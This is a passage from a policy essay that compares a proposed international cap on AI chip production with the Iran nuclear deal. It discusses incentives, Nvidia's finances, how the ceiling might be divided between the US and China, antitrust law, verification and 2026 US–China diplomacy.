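Iran got sanctions relief, which was easy to provide because the other parties only had to stop penalizing it. Hinderstein's rule is that every side has to believe it has won. Most of the countries in a fab agreement are not under sanctions, so they would need some other reason to sign.

China is the exception, because a cap could let it buy lithography tools that export controls now deny it, as long as each one counted toward its ceiling. The Netherlands would gain too, since China is a large market for the Dutch toolmaker ASML. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's 2024 sales there at nearly $12 billion, more than a third of the company's revenue. But tool sales would be harder to reverse than sanctions relief. Sanctions on Iran returned 30 days after a complaint, whereas China would keep any machines already delivered. The tools should therefore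 arrive in stages, after inspections have begun to work.

The United States would get restraint from China, its only serious rival, and inspectors inside Chinese fabs. In exchange, it would give up its lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous American leaders believe AI is. If they see it mainly as an industry they are winning, China can offer nothing to make up for the loss.

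### Nvidia's profits and AI debt

Iran's centrifuges earned almost nothing, while Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. About 93% of the revenue came from data centers.

A cap costs chipmakers more the longer governments wait to impose it. The ceiling of 333,000 H100-equivalents a month would have been a 78% cut in late 2025. If the world's stock tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI projected, chipmakers made an average of about 3.3 million a month that year, and the same ceiling would now be a 90% cut. At unchanged prices, that would cost Nvidia about $97 billion of its $108 billion in quarterly data center revenue.

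Governments could afford to buy surplus machines, since a hundred EUV tools would cost about $20 billion. But they could hardly replace Nvidia's profits, which are running at about $260 billion a year.

Scarcity would raise chip prices, though, just as OPEC raises oil prices by limiting production. Nvidia would have to charge ten times as much to keep all its revenue, which few customers could pay, but tripling its prices would preserve 30% of that revenue. Companies that already own many chips would also benefit, because their chips would hold their value for longer.

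The companies most at risk would be those that have borrowed to build data centers and don't yet have the chips to fill them. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

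A sudden cap would end that expectation. Lowering the cap in announced steps would hurt lenders less but would give companies time to stockpile chips. The best time for a cap might be just after a crash, when orders had already fallen and it would cost less.

### Everyone else who needs chips

Iran could give up most of its enrichment without losing any electricity, because Russia fueled its only nuclear power plant. Advanced fabs make chips for phones and computers as well as for AI, but a cap on accelerators, memory stacks and packaging would mostly spare those products. It could even make them cheaper, because memory makers that sold fewer stacks for AI would have more wafers for ordinary DRAM. Phone and PC makers might therefore support a cap that AI companies opposed.

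People who use AI would lose more. If chips last five years, production of 333,000 H100-equivalents a month would maintain a world stock of about 20 million. The world had roughly that many at the end of 2025, when OpenAI served about a billion users with less than a tenth of them. The stock projected for the end of 2026 is three times as large. Existing services could survive with 20 million, but new ones would have to compete with them for chips.

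To help meet Iran's civilian needs, the other parties to the nuclear deal promised fuel for the Tehran research reactor. A chip agreement could similarly guarantee approved users time in monitored data centers. A country with no chip industry might prefer that to today's market, where it has to outbid American cloud companies.

### Dividing the ceiling between rivals

The Iran deal's other parties did not care whether its limits were fair to Iran's industry compared with their own. In a deal to cap AI chip fabrication, the United States and China would care a great deal about such fairness, and each obvious way to divide the cap favors one of them.

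The American Enterprise Institute puts China's chip production at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led industry. Huawei shipped about 3% as much as everyone else in late 2025, but most of its accelerators that year contained processors that TSMC had made before US sanctions stopped the supply. The example below uses 1.5%, so the US-aligned industry starts at 1.46 million H100-equivalents a month and the Chinese industry at about 22,000. The last two columns show how long each side, limited to its permitted rate, would take to make the 4 million that a violator still needed in the earlier examples.

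| Rule | US-aligned output a month | Chinese output a month | US-aligned time to make 4 million | Chinese time to make 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at late-2025 rates | 1.46 million | 22,000 | 2.7 months | 15 years |
| Equal percentage cuts, total of 333,000 | 328,000 | 5,000 | 12 months | Over 65 years |
| Equal ceilings, total of 333,000 | 166,500 | 166,500 | 2 years | 2 years |
| A bargained split, total of 333,000 | 283,000 | 50,000 | 14 months | Almost 7 years |

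A freeze would suit the United States best because it would preserve a lead of 66 to 1 over China. It would also give China less than three months' warning of an American breakout. Equal percentage cuts would keep the same ratio and leave China with an industry too small to matter, though they sound fair. Equal ceilings would cut US-aligned production by 89% while letting China's grow more than sevenfold.

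If warning time is all that matters, equal ceilings are the best rule, because they make the faster side as slow as possible for any given total. They could also allow more chips overall. If each side had a ceiling of 333,000, each would have a year's warning of a breakout by the other, and the world could make twice as many chips as under a single ceiling of that size. This assumes that the two would not break out together and that neither could seize the other's fabs. The second assumption is a large one while most US-aligned processors come from Taiwan.

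The US Congress seems very unlikely to approve equal ceilings for China and the US-aligned countries, because chips made under the US-aligned ceiling would have to supply America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and most of their trading partners, while China's would supply mainly China. The two sides would more likely negotiate an unequal split, perhaps with China's share rising each year that inspections go well. But unequal ratios can cause lasting resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American and British levels, and Japan abandoned the treaty system in the 1930s.

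The base year would also matter. Huawei hoped to produce 1.6 million dies in 2026, so a freeze at 2025 levels would erase an expansion that China has already paid for.

The US-aligned countries would also have to divide their share among themselves. Most of it would go to Taiwan if quotas were based on where fabs are, and to the United States if they were based on who designs the chips. Basing quotas on where the finished chips are installed would fit the purpose better, because a government that breaks the agreement can immediately use the chips on its own territory. Taiwan would then have little quota to sell, so it would need to be paid for the factories it left idle.

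### Would a production limit be an illegal cartel?

Companies could not simply agree on a ceiling among themselves. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety.

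The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output like price-fixing, which is illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

The subscribers still have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and executives can make similar speeches without an agreement. Chipmakers that signed a private production limit could not argue that they had never agreed. The memory makers would be at particular risk because Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices.

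A cap imposed by governments avoids most of this antitrust risk. Each company would be obeying a law or the terms of its license, so there would be no agreement between competitors to punish. US law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for such a rule. The risk would return if officials set only a national total and left chipmakers to negotiate their shares in private. Governments should therefore assign each company's quota themselves, and competition authorities in Europe, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would have to accept those quotas.

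Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, reach a similar conclusion about limits on AI models. Leicht argues that the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, write the industry's consensus into law so that nobody could defect, and then extend it abroad. He adds that some people say the president could also use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

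Legality would not make a cap popular. Customers would pay higher prices whether a cartel or a government had reduced the supply.

### Where chips are easier than centrifuges

A fab cap has some practical advantages over the Iran deal. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML makes every EUV tool and ships 90% of immersion DUV tools. ASML's sales records would therefore show where nearly all the important new machines went.

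The purchase of the machines would also be hard to hide in a budget, since twenty EUV tools would cost about $4 billion, not counting the fab. Their owners also depend on foreign engineers for servicing, although nobody knows how long they could manage without that help.

Many of these companies also report to shareholders, which Iran's atomic energy agency did not. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia publish their sales and expansion plans every quarter, and inspectors could compare those with what the companies declared under the agreement. Inspectors would need this check most in China, but it would be weaker there because Huawei is privately owned and says much less about its chips.

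### Warning without a ceiling

Governments could avoid the fight over shares by agreeing to warn each other about large AI training runs instead of limiting chip production. Daley examines such a bargain between the United States and China. Each could conduct a run above a stated size only if it declared the run to the other in advance and monitors were watching. A jointly run technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could go on building more powerful systems.

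Daley calls an agreement to give warning a weaker bargain than a cap, and assumes a deal is possible without trying to show that it is. Such an agreement makes sense if both countries expect development to continue, neither thinks a short lead would become permanent, and being surprised would do more harm than secrecy does good. If a large enough lead in AI would be decisive, the leader has no reason to warn its rival. That objection applies even more strongly to a cap, which would require the leader to give up the lead itself.

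Monitoring causes problems even without a ceiling. Records that show whether a training run is legal can also reveal how a laboratory works and how quickly a country could mobilize its chips, and better analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. Governments that fear spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

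Daley proposes designing monitoring so that a country can check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept, and starting joint technical trials before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Trials of AI monitoring would have to move much faster, and they could begin unofficially.

Chipmakers could take part in a similar exchange. Each side would declare its lithography tools, wafer output and finished accelerators, and inspectors would check the figures without enforcing a limit. Nobody would have to agree on shares or compensate Nvidia, and chipmakers could report to their governments without discussing output with competitors.

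The disadvantage is that fabs produce chips quickly. At the 2026 average of 3.3 million H100-equivalents a month, they would make 4 million in about five weeks, so a monthly report might give governments one chance to notice. Rising output would not be a violation. Without a cap, a 100-day training run would give more warning than fab output, provided that monitors saw the run from the beginning.

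Warning could still be a useful first stage. The Iran deal followed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, under which each side took partial steps before the larger ones. Hinderstein thinks this helped because the parties did not trust each other. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and building up to limits. Production declarations would give negotiators the baseline they need to set a ceiling, but a government that expected a ceiling would have a reason to inflate its figures or expand quickly beforehand.

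### What Washington and Beijing have said

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had proposed limiting chip production in its public statements on joint AI safety. In September, after American AI executives called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Leicht describes Trump as uninterested in a slowdown. Singer thinks Beijing's view could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

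The two presidents met at the White House later that month. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement still called it AI, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

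Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He also pressed Trump at the meeting on Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that a cap would cover. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

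Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke calls this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

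The incident channel comes closest to the kind of warning Daley describes. But in September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.
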